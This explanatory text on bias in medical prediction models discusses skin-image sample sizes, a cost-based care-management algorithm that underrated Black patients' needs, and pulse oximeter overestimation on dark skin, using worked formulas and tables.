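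Suppose the floor is 0.10 for both light and dark skin and the sampling part is 2/√*n*. With 10,000 images of light skin, the error on light skin is 0.10 + 2/100 = 0.12. With 400 images of dark skin, the error on dark skin is 0.10 + 2/20 = 0.20. If the team adds 1,200 images of dark skin, *n* becomes 1,600 and the error falls to 0.15, because quadrupling the number of images halves the sampling part. Adding 1,200 images of light skin instead would lower the error on light skin by only about 0.001.

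The sampling part exists because a model trained on 400 images depends heavily on which 400 the team happened to collect. If most of the benign lesions came from one clinic, the model may treat that clinic's lighting as a sign that a lesion is benign. Another 400 images would produce a different rule with different mistakes. As the sample grows, these chance effects tend to average out.

Chen and colleagues call this part of the error "variance". They divide the rest into noise, the error that even the best possible rule would make with the recorded features, and bias, a poor fit between the type of model and the true pattern. Bias in this sense is different from data bias. More examples reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and additional features, such as the patient's history, reduce noise.

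They tested this on census data by predicting whether people earned more than $50,000. Enlarging the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. The fitted curve suggests that a gap of about 0.04 would remain even with unlimited data.

As in the childhood-obesity study, a smaller group can have the lower error. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients, Hispanic patients had the lowest error although they made up only 3.4% of the sample, compared with 70.8% for white patients. This can happen when the lowest error any model could reach is lower for the smaller group, by enough to outweigh the effect of having less data.

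### When images of one group help another

The formula above assumes that a model learns about dark skin only from images of dark skin. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) add a term for the whole training set:

error = *σ*²*n*_group^(−*p*) + *τ*²*n*_all^(−*q*) + *δ*.

The first term covers what is specific to the group, and the second covers what all groups share. For skin images, the shared part might include irregular borders, which a model can learn from images of any patient.

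If we split the earlier sampling part equally between the two terms, the error on dark skin is 0.10 + 1/√*n*_dark + 1/√*n*_all.

| Training images | Error on dark skin |
|---|---|
| 400 dark | 0.200 |
| 400 dark, 10,000 light | 0.160 |
| 400 dark, 20,000 light | 0.157 |
| 1,600 dark, 10,000 light | 0.134 |

The first 10,000 images of light skin greatly help the model classify images of dark skin. The next 10,000 add almost nothing because the model has already learned most of what the two kinds of image have in common. Adding 1,200 more images of dark skin would help much more than adding that second 10,000.

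Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to ISIC skin images grouped by the patient's age. Images of older patients improved predictions for patients under 55, but images of younger patients did little to improve predictions for those aged 55 and over. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact estimates, because quite different values can fit the same data.

They also derive how a team should divide a fixed number of images. Suppose 10% of patients have dark skin, and the group-specific term shrinks with the square root of the group's sample size, at the same rate for both groups. Each group's best share of the images is proportional to its share of patients raised to the power 2/3, which gives dark skin about 19%. In this case, over-sampling the minority to that share minimizes the average error across all patients.

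Giving existing images more weight during training is a weaker remedy. In Rolf and colleagues' tests, it helped most when a group's share was very small, but less than a better-composed sample would have. Daneshjou and colleagues tried three training methods meant to even out DeepDerm's performance across groups, but its AUC on dark skin stayed between 0.45 and 0.50. They grouped the images by source rather than by skin tone, so they did not directly test giving images of dark skin more weight.

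In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) suggest why a group's share of the training data matters only in some cases. Before its final step, a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers. If people with the same diagnosis get similar lists whichever group they belong to, the final step can learn from either group. Let *ε* be the largest difference between the groups in the probability that an image's list falls in any given region. Changing the mix of groups used to train the final step can change one group's accuracy by at most 2*ε* plus the change in overall accuracy. With *ε* = 0.02 and no change in overall accuracy, the limit is 4 percentage points.

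In the experiments, leaving out one of HAM10000's original sources lowered accuracy on images from that source by almost 10%. On chest X-rays, leaving out an age group made no difference. Image attributes, such as the source or the angle of an X-ray, generally separated the lists more than demographic attributes did. The experiments did not cover skin tone, which is a demographic trait but also changes the appearance of almost every part of a skin photograph. Skin tone may therefore act more like a change of camera than like a patient's age. The HAM10000 model's large gain on dark skin after fine-tuning is consistent with this.

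### Labels made by eye

The labels on skin images can also have measurement bias. Biopsies confirmed the diagnosis for only 68.8% of the cancer images that Wen and colleagues found in public sets. Dermatologists often label other images by looking at them.

Daneshjou and colleagues had three dermatologists judge the DDI photographs and compared their majority vote with the biopsies. Among common diseases, the majority identified 93% of the cancers on light skin but only 62% of those on dark skin. They also raised fewer false alarms on dark skin (21% against 39%), and the AUC was almost the same for both groups. The dermatologists could apparently rank lesions equally well in both groups but needed stronger signs to call one malignant on dark skin. The 62% figure is based on 16 cancers, and dermatologists in a clinic would also examine the patient.

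If developers used such votes as labels, a cancer on dark skin would be more likely to be labelled benign. This label bias would raise the error floor for dark skin. If the floor rose from 0.10 to 0.16, the error at 1,600 images would rise from 0.15 to 0.21, and adding more images labelled the same way could not bring it below 0.16.

Label bias probably explains little of the gap in the older models, because their training sets contained so few images of dark skin that errors in those labels could have little effect. Every cancer in HAM10000 had a biopsy, yet the model trained on it had the largest gap of the three. The shortage of images is therefore the better explanation, but label bias could limit the benefit of collecting more. A team that collects thousands of new photographs of dark skin will need biopsy results for many of them. Even biopsies have a selective-labels problem, since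 doctors biopsy only the lesions that worry them. If doctors need stronger signs before they biopsy a lesion on dark skin, they will miss some early cancers there.

The features may be faulty too. Daneshjou and colleagues mention that cameras can distort the colour of dark skin and that redness is harder to capture on it, although dermatologists' ratings of image quality in DDI did not differ significantly between light and dark skin. The count of dark-skin images also depends on an imperfect measurement, the Fitzpatrick scale. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* points out that the scale was not designed as a general measure of skin tone.

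### Historical causes of the shortage

*Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) lists historical discrimination among the causes of representation bias, and such discrimination may well have contributed to the shortage of dark-skin images. Cross and colleagues trace bias in medical AI to long-standing inequality in health systems. But melanoma is also less common in people with dark skin, so even a fair and proportional sample would contain few cases. The remedy is still to fix the sample, as it is for clinical trials that left out women.

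Historical bias in the strict sense could remain even if the training data included enough pictures of dark skin. If doctors continue to diagnose melanoma late in patients with dark skin, a large and correctly labelled sample of those patients would show mostly advanced cancers. A model trained on it could learn to recognise late melanoma on dark skin but miss early melanoma. To prevent this, developers would have to seek out pictures of early melanoma on dark skin.

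## Health spending used as a measure of health need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses a team of dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. One widely used tool ranked patients by how much it predicted their care would cost in the following year. It has become the standard example of label bias because it predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients but gave White patients the same ranking as considerably sicker Black patients.

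Developers usually keep such tools secret, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the tool's inputs, label and predictions, along with the patients' health records. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

### Sicker patients at the same score

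The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The tool used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict total medical spending in the next year. Its inputs did not include race. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

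At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. A count of conditions does not measure their severity, so the researchers also compared blood pressure and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher, which implies a 30% difference in mortality.

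The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A real model would probably not produce such a large change. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which are not available when a model makes its predictions, and it never swapped in a sick White patient from below the cutoff. When the team trained a model to predict chronic conditions, 26.7% of the patients in its top 3% were Black.

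Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients (an average of 1.90, against 1.20), but spending on them was only 12% higher ($8,442 a year, against $7,540). Their scores were also slightly higher. A simple comparison of spending would have missed the problem. Among patients with the same number of conditions, spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients. Holding the specific illnesses constant as well reduced the difference to $1,144.

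Lack of insurance can't explain this difference, since everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that problems with transport, work or childcare may keep poorer patients from care, and that discrimination and distrust may also keep Black patients from it. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more preventive care than those assigned to White doctors. Black patients in the hospital study had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests late treatment. Some White patients may have received unnecessary care, which would also make spending a poor measure of need.

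### How a cost label shifts the cutoff

Suppose each chronic condition generates *c* dollars of spending a year. In one group of patients *c* is $2,500, and in a second group it is $2,000 because those patients have less access to care. A perfect cost predictor gives a patient with *N* conditions a score of *R* = *cN*. If the programme admits patients who score at least $10,000, a patient needs *N* ≥ 10,000/*c* conditions to get in, which is four in the first group and five in the second.

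| Chronic conditions | Spending, first group | Admitted? | Spending, second group | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $7,500 | No | $6,000 | No |
| 4 | $10,000 | Yes | $8,000 | No |
| 5 | $12,500 | Yes | $10,000 | Yes |

The model is perfectly calibrated for cost, because patients with a score of *r* later cost *r* dollars in both groups. They average *r*/2,500 conditions in the first group and *r*/2,000 in the second. At every score, patients in the second group therefore have 25% more conditions, close to the 26% difference that Obermeyer and colleagues found at the 97th percentile.

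The real tool was also well calibrated for cost. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059, respectively. A developer who tested the tool only against spending would have found little wrong with it.

Neither better cost prediction nor more records can remove the gap, since the invented model already predicts cost without error.

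Leaving race out of the model's inputs doesn't remove the gap either. In the example, a patient with five conditions who cost $10,000 last year will probably cost about $10,000 again, and the model can predict this from past spending without data on the patient's race.

### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Suppose the developers now remove past spending, so that the model uses only the number of conditions. If the groups are equally large at every level of illness, the model will predict the average cost of $2,250 per condition. That comes to $9,000 for four conditions and $11,250 for five, so patients in both groups qualify at five. The model now ranks patients correctly by need, but it predicts cost less accurately. For patients with five conditions, its prediction is $1,250 too low in the first group and $1,250 too high in the second.

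Dividing the predictions by $2,250 converts them into numbers of conditions. For patients with five conditions, the model without past spending predicts 5.0 in both groups. The model with past spending predicts 5.6 in the first group and 4.4 in the second.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove a general version of this result. Let *Y* be the true outcome (need), *Y*′ the proxy (cost), *X* the existing features and *Z* an extra feature. The full model predicts E[*Y*′ | *X*, *Z*], the average cost of people who share both *X* and *Z*, while the simple model predicts E[*Y*′ | *X*]. If

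Cov(E[*Y*′ | *X*, *Z*], *Y* | *X*) ≤ 0,

then the simple model predicts need at least as well as the full one, as measured by expected squared error. The condition means that, among people with the same *X*, those with higher predictions from the full model don't tend to have greater need. Adding *Z* gives these people different predictions where they used to have the same one, and the differences add error unless they follow differences in need.

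When the full model is linear in *Z*, the condition holds if, among people with the same *X*, *Z* is positively correlated with cost and negatively correlated with need, or the reverse. This could easily happen in medicine if, for example, two patients each have three recorded diagnoses, but one lives beside a clinic and the other lives two hours away. The first will probably spend more next year, but the second may well be sicker, because a person who rarely sees a doctor has to be quite ill to collect three diagnoses. Living near a clinic would then predict higher spending and lower need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues make the same argument about heavily policed neighbourhoods, where including a person's address can improve predictions of arrest but worsen predictions of crime.

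This problem comes from systematic errors in the proxy. If cost differed from need only by random noise unrelated to the features, adding features would generally help.

They tested the idea on a synthetic copy of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released instead of the original to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future cost, one using 150 features, including demographics and past spending, and the other using only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

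Unlike the commercial tool, the larger model included race, so the test doesn't show how much harm past spending does by itself. The theorem is also hard to apply, because a developer without a record of need can't calculate how a feature correlates with need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome in a small group of people, or simulating it under a range of assumptions.

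### Choosing between labels

Obermeyer and colleagues tested how the choice of label affected the results. They trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of their data, leaving race out of the inputs, and tested them on the rest. One model predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

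| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Black patients made up almost twice the share of the top group when the model predicted chronic conditions instead of total cost. That group accounted for less of the total cost but nearly as much of the avoidable cost. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care-management programmes mainly prevent medical emergencies and don't reduce costs overall. A health system that switched from predicting total cost to predicting chronic conditions would therefore lose little of the programme's potential savings.

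Each alternative has weaknesses. Avoidable cost misses people who stay away from hospitals even when seriously ill. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones, so, like spending, it can understate illness among people with poor access to care. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) largely avoided this problem in a diabetes model by using survey data that included a blood test.

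None of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, but some very sick patients may gain little from extra appointments. To test the assumption, researchers would have to estimate how each patient would do with and without the programme.

Enrolment can also distort later records. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, point out that a treatment programme can raise a patient's costs while improving their health. The next cost model trained on those records could treat the cost of successful care as a sign of greater need. Guerdan and colleagues count this as a separate problem from measurement error. Replacing cost with a health label wouldn't solve it, because patients whose health the programme had improved might then appear to need it less.

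### Attempts to correct the scores

The hospital's doctors reviewed patients above the 55th percentile, so they could have corrected some of the tool's errors. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the doctors had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score, the share would have been 26.9%.

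After Obermeyer and colleagues reported their findings to the tool's developer, the company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the features and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

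### Unequal access or a poor label?

Representation bias is an unlikely explanation. A shortage of Black patients in the training data would probably have made the cost predictions worse for them, but the tool was about equally well calibrated for cost in both groups.

Historical bias is more plausible. The insurance records correctly show how much insurers and patients paid, and Black patients' lower spending at the same level of illness reflects unequal access to care. If the tool's purpose was to predict spending, it accurately predicted the effects of that inequality. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified the developer as Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. According to NBC News' *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*, Optum replied that its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

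On this reading, the lasting remedy is to give patients equal access to care, which a developer can't do. Suresh and Guttag suggest deliberate over-sampling for historical bias, but which patients are over-sampled would matter here. In the invented example, tripling the number of second-group patients would still leave their spending at $2,000 per condition. The developers would have to over-sample the patients in that group who spent unusually large amounts, and to do that well they would need to estimate what the group would spend with equal access.

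The case can also be read as measurement bias, which is how Coots and colleagues classify it. On this reading, the label is meant to measure need, but spending understates need more for Black patients. The remedy is to replace spending with a different label.

Which reading is right depends on what the score is for. If an insurer used it to set next year's budget, spending would be the construct and there would be no measurement bias. But the hospital used it to find patients with complex health needs. The programme was also meant to save money, which partly supports using cost as the label, but total cost is still a poor choice if the programme can reduce only avoidable costs.

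When the developer changed only the label in its experiment, most of the gap disappeared, which is strong evidence of measurement bias. The childbirth calculator's developers had no better label to switch to.

Changing the label doesn't remove the underlying injustice. A patient who gets a place in the programme may still have no way to reach the clinic. Black patients' greater burden of illness may be a result of past injustice, and a model trained on chronic conditions will reproduce that difference. Here, reproducing it directs more help to Black patients, whereas the childbirth calculator's lower scores could mean they lose the chance to attempt labour. Whether a model that accurately reproduces the effects of injustice causes harm therefore depends partly on how people use its predictions.

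### Products and rules since 2019

After the study appeared, two New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, demanding that it show the tool, which Optum sold as Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that Obermeyer's team was working with the developer on a solution. It is unclear from public accounts whether Optum put the new label into its product.

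Other companies have responded to the study's findings. Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm, tested two of its Medicare models for bias as the study defined it and found no sign of it. These models rely on diagnoses, which is consistent with Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' argument for using health features and leaving out past spending. Waymark, which works with Medicaid patients, predicts avoidable emergency visits and hospital stays, and says its model has neutralised the underestimation of Black patients' needs found in common cost-based models. Both companies were assessing their own products. In 2024, Coots and colleagues still described predicting future expenses as a common strategy.

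In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule against discrimination in health programmes. The official text on GovInfo has a section on "patient care decision support tools". Organisations covered by the rule must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use clinical algorithms and predictive analytics, according to ADA News' *New federal rules on nondiscrimination in health care*. A court later struck down the parts on gender identity, but a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register confirmed that the rest remained in force.

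HHS has since narrowed how it determines discrimination under Title VI, the civil-rights law that covers race in federally funded programmes. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule that ends the use of disparate impact, meaning unequal harm from a policy that may look neutral. A complaint about a cost label would probably depend on disparate impact, because the tool did not use race and its developers may not have intended to discriminate. It is unclear how the change affects the 2024 requirements for decision tools.

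Yesil (2026) reports in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* that HHS has also dropped a requirement for software vendors to publish model cards, which are standard descriptions of predictive tools. Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, has promised to keep providing this information voluntarily, but smaller vendors don't have to. Hospitals that buy from them may have to ask whether a risk score predicts illness or spending.

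## Pulse oximeter readings that are less accurate on dark skin

Measurement bias can affect a model's features as well as its label. Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a fingertip, tend to read slightly too high on dark skin. Hospitals store these readings in patients' records, and a model that uses them can classify a dangerously ill patient as stable.

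### How the device estimates oxygen

Oxygen saturation is the share of haemoglobin, the protein that makes blood red, that is carrying oxygen. A laboratory instrument can measure it directly in a sample of arterial blood. A pulse oximeter estimates it from how blood absorbs light, because haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared light than haemoglobin without it.

The device sends both kinds of light through the finger. Skin, bone and veins absorb a nearly constant amount, but each heartbeat pushes blood into the arteries and briefly dims the light. For each colour, the device divides this pulsing part of the signal (AC) by the steady part (DC), and then compares the two results:

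*R* = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_infrared / DC_infrared)

A calibration curve converts *R* into a reading. Manufacturers work it out from healthy volunteers who breathe low-oxygen air while blood samples show their true saturation. A common textbook approximation is 110 − 25*R*, so an *R* of 0.88 gives a reading of 88% and an *R* of 0.76 gives 91%.

Skin pigment can raise the reading because the red light covers a band of wavelengths, and pigment absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. The light that gets through has a slightly longer average wavelength, at which haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less, and this lowers *R* and raises the reading. If pigment blocked half the light at every wavelength in the band, AC and DC would both halve and *R* would stay the same. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* describes a simulation in which the width of the red band affected the size of the error. Experiments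 on live pigs in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* also found that pigment weakened the red signal's response to changes in oxygen.

### How often the device misses low oxygen

The problem drew wide attention in 2020, when doctors at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes. For readings of 92% to 96%, they counted how often the true saturation was below 88%. At their hospital, this happened with 11.7% of such readings in Black patients and 3.6% in White patients. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

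*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* criticizes the Michigan study for pooling devices from several manufacturers. Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, write that differences between hospitals can look like racial bias if poorer hospitals treat sicker patients, whose weak circulation makes oximeters less accurate. Differences between hospitals can't explain the threefold gap within the Michigan hospital, which barely changed when the doctors adjusted for age, sex and circulation. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of general wards run by the Veterans Health Administration, also found that oximeters missed low oxygen more often in Black patients.

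Those studies used race in place of skin tone. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin colour with an instrument in 903 intensive-care patients in England. They tested five fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service had given people with covid-19 to use at home. At the same true oxygen saturation, readings were on average only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

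The home scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When the true saturation was 92% or less, the devices read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements on light skin, depending on the model, and in 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin. False alarms were less common on dark skin. All five devices read too low at high saturations, so the upward shift on dark skin could make readings more accurate in healthy people.

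Some studies have found smaller gaps or none. Martin and colleagues cite two earlier prospective studies of about 400 patients each. One found larger errors on darker skin, and the other found no effect. In both studies, researchers judged skin tone subjectively. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, a retrospective study of 579 patients, found that average errors differed by less than one point between grades of skin colour, with no clinically significant link.

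Barros and colleagues also found no evidence of a skin-tone effect in 100 Brazilian patients, ten of whom had dark skin. But for two of their three devices, readings were an estimated 2 points higher on dark skin than on light skin, a larger difference than in the English study. The margin of error ran from about 1 point lower to almost 5 points higher, so the study was too small to contradict the English one.

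It is less clear how much the missed cases harm patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of earlier studies, found that patients with hidden low oxygen generally do worse, but found insufficient evidence on whether the resulting harm differs by race.

### How the error reaches a model

Suppose two patients have a true saturation of 88%, and a monitoring model raises an alarm when the reading falls below 90%. The oximeter reads 88% for the patient with light skin and 91% for the patient with dark skin, so only the first patient triggers the alarm. If the error stays at 3 points, the second patient's saturation must fall below 87% before the alarm sounds.

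Readings also vary at random. Let *b* be the average error and *σ* the standard deviation of the random part. If the random part follows a bell curve, the chance that a patient at 88% gets a reading of 90% or more is

1 − Φ((2 − *b*)/*σ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses a *σ* of 2 points. Its last column gives the root-mean-square error, √(*b*² + *σ*²), which is the usual measure of an oximeter's accuracy.

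| Average error | Chance of no alarm at 88% | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 16% | 2.0 |
| 1 point | 31% | 2.2 |
| 1.5 points | 40% | 2.5 |
| 3 points | 69% | 3.6 |

An average error of one point almost doubles the number of missed patients but hardly changes the root-mean-square error. Martin and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) used the same 90% cutoff as this example on another dataset and found hidden low oxygen in 6.6% of observations on light skin, 6.2% on medium skin and 18.9% on dark skin.

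The error carries over into clinical scores in the same way. For most patients, Britain's National Early Warning Score adds three points for a reading of 91% or lower, two for 92–93%, one for 94–95% and none above that. A patient whose true saturation is 91% but whose oximeter reads 94% gets one point instead of three, and may wait longer for a doctor.

A trained model can partly adapt to faulty readings, because it learns what happened to earlier patients with the same reading. Suppose that among patients with a reading of 91%, four-fifths have light skin and a true saturation of 91%, and one-fifth have dark skin and a true saturation of 88%. If 5% of the first group and 15% of the second later collapse, the model will predict a risk of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7% for both groups, which is 8 points too low for the patients with dark skin. The hospital can detect this error by comparing predicted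 and actual collapse rates in each group.

### When the label comes from the same reading

This check fails if the label also comes from the oximeter. Developers may define severe illness as a reading below 90%, since nearly every patient has oximeter readings and far fewer have blood samples. The patient whose true oxygen saturation is 88% but whose oximeter reads 91% is then recorded as not severely ill. The model raises no alarm, and its prediction counts as correct because it matches the label.

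In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with light skin and 100 with dark skin, every patient has a true saturation of 88%. The oximeter's average error is zero on light skin and one percentage point on dark skin.

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 84 | 69 |
| Missed, according to blood samples | 16 | 31 |
| Missed, according to the oximeter label | 0 | 0 |

The model appears perfect for both groups, and severe illness appears less common among patients with dark skin. If the model had to predict severity from other features, such as age and breathing rate, adding skin tone as a feature would lower its predicted risk for patients with dark skin.

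Blood samples would identify the 31 missed patients, but doctors are less likely to order a sample when the oximeter reading looks safe. A check that uses only existing samples therefore has a selective-labels problem and may miss many of the patients it is meant to find.

*Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) shows how hard it is to evaluate a model against oximeter readings. Its developers built a neural network that estimates blood oxygen from a person's breathing, and used oximeter readings as the ground truth. The oximeter readings were higher on average in Black subjects than in White subjects, while the network's estimates were more similar for the two groups. The developers concluded that the network had corrected or reduced the oximeters' bias. That may be right, but a network whose estimates were closer to the overall average would also shrink the difference.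 If the network did correct the bias, a test against the oximeter would count the corrections as errors.

### Correcting the error with race or skin tone

If the label is accurate, a model that includes group as a feature can sometimes correct for a faulty feature. In the example of patients whose oximeters read 91%, a model that includes skin tone would correctly predict a 5% risk of collapse for patients with light skin and 15% for those with dark skin, even if no one had built in a correction for the oximeter's error.

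Subtracting each race's average error from the reading works less well. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) finds that the spread of the errors also differs by race. Suppose *σ* is 2 points in one group and 3 in another. Even with the average error perfectly corrected, the alarm would miss 16% of patients at 88% in the first group and 25% in the second.

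Race is also a crude substitute for skin tone. Subtracting the average error for Black patients from their readings would cause false alarms for those with lighter skin and leave readings too high for those with the darkest skin. But *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* points out that hospitals rarely measure skin tone, so a model trained on existing records usually can't use it. *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models* tests formulas that include skin tone, but only in computer simulations.

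### Family history of colorectal cancer

The quality of family history data can also vary by race. A relative's colorectal cancer raises a person's risk, but the records may show no family history because the patient doesn't know or the doctor didn't ask. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) tested whether a model could account for these differences in data quality if it knew a patient's race.

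The data covered 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, of whom 69% were Black and the rest White. Most had joined the study at community health centres in the south-eastern United States. A family history of colorectal cancer was reported by 5.9% of Black participants and 8.4% of White participants. Another 7.2% of Black participants and 4.4% of White participants didn't know whether they had one. Yet a slightly larger share of Black participants developed the cancer within ten years (1.5%, compared with 1.3%).

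With age held constant, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 for White participants and by 0.98 for Black participants, so it was almost useless for predicting a Black participant's risk. The researchers then built two models with standard risk factors such as age, screening history and smoking: one without race, and one that included race and let the effect of family history differ between Black and White participants.

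| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of family history on the odds, White participants | × 1.26 | × 1.80 |
| Effect of family history on the odds, Black participants | × 1.26 | × 1.02 |
| AUC, Black participants | 0.608 | 0.611 |
| AUC, White participants | 0.612 | 0.613 |
| Black share of the half with the highest predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |

The model without race underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants' risk. With race added, the model was better calibrated for both groups and would have selected more Black participants for screening. The race terms in the childbirth calculator, by contrast, lowered Black women's scores.

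But the gain in AUC was tiny, and poor records of family history probably explain only part of the results. If Black and White participants were equally likely to have a family history, about 2.5% of Black participants would have one that they hadn't reported. If these people had 1.8 times the usual odds, they would raise the risk among Black participants with no reported history by about 2%. If 10% had an unreported history, the increase would be about 8%. But among people with no reported history, the model gave Black participants 38% higher odds than White participants, so most of the rise in the Black share of the high-risk half probably came from the general race term. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher odds to several causes, including unequal screening and access to care.

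Missing reports can't explain why family history had almost no predictive value for Black participants, because those who did report a family history should still have had a higher risk. Mistaken reports, such as confusing a relative's stomach cancer with colorectal cancer, would weaken the link more. The true effect is also uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.29 times the odds.

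Zink and colleagues repeated the analysis with controls for education, income and insurance, and with other ways of coding family history and cancer, and the results held. They acknowledge that adding race may not help when the label is biased. For example, if doctors had missed more cancers in Black participants, a model that included race could underestimate their risk. The results support including race when a feature predicts the outcome differently across groups, but they are weaker evidence that under-reporting causes the difference.

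### US guidance on testing oximeters

Before selling an oximeter, manufacturers test the finished device on volunteers. The international standard requires only ten people and sets no rule about skin tone. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that at least two volunteers have dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of FDA clearance summaries since 2016 contained any term for race, ethnicity or skin colour. Some manufacturers may have tested people with dark skin without mentioning it in the summary.

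FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) recommends testing on at least 150 volunteers, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. For saturations above 85%, the average error should differ by less than 1.5 points between groups. Martin and colleagues consider this limit too loose because differences within it led to many more missed cases on dark skin in their study. The draft excludes general wellness products, which include many of the oximeters sold in pharmacies and online, according to MedTech Dive.

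The draft was still not final in October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had listed it as "under construction", and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year. Until it is final, the 2013 recommendations remain in place, and neither version is binding. Manufacturers still promote devices by their root-mean-square error. In July 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reported an error of 1.6% for a new sensor across diverse skin tones.

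### From calibration data to hospital data

The same oximeter fault can be representation bias in one dataset and measurement bias in another. Suppose a manufacturer calibrates an oximeter on nine volunteers with light skin and one with dark skin. The blood samples are accurate, but the calibration curve mostly fits light skin. This looks like representation bias in the calibration data. A hospital then uses the device and stores its readings, which are too high on dark skin. In the hospital's data, the fault is measurement bias, even if the patients perfectly represent the population.

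Recruiting more volunteers with dark skin may not fix the calibration. Suppose the same *R* means a saturation of 91% on light skin but 88% on dark skin. With nine light-skinned volunteers and one dark-skinned volunteer, the fitted curve would give a reading of 90.7%. With equal numbers, it would give 89.5%, which is 1.5 points too low on light skin and 1.5 points too high on dark skin. The 3-point gap between the groups would remain, because *R* relates to saturation differently on light and dark skin. This is also measurement bias in the calibration data, and using one curve for both groups adds aggregation bias.

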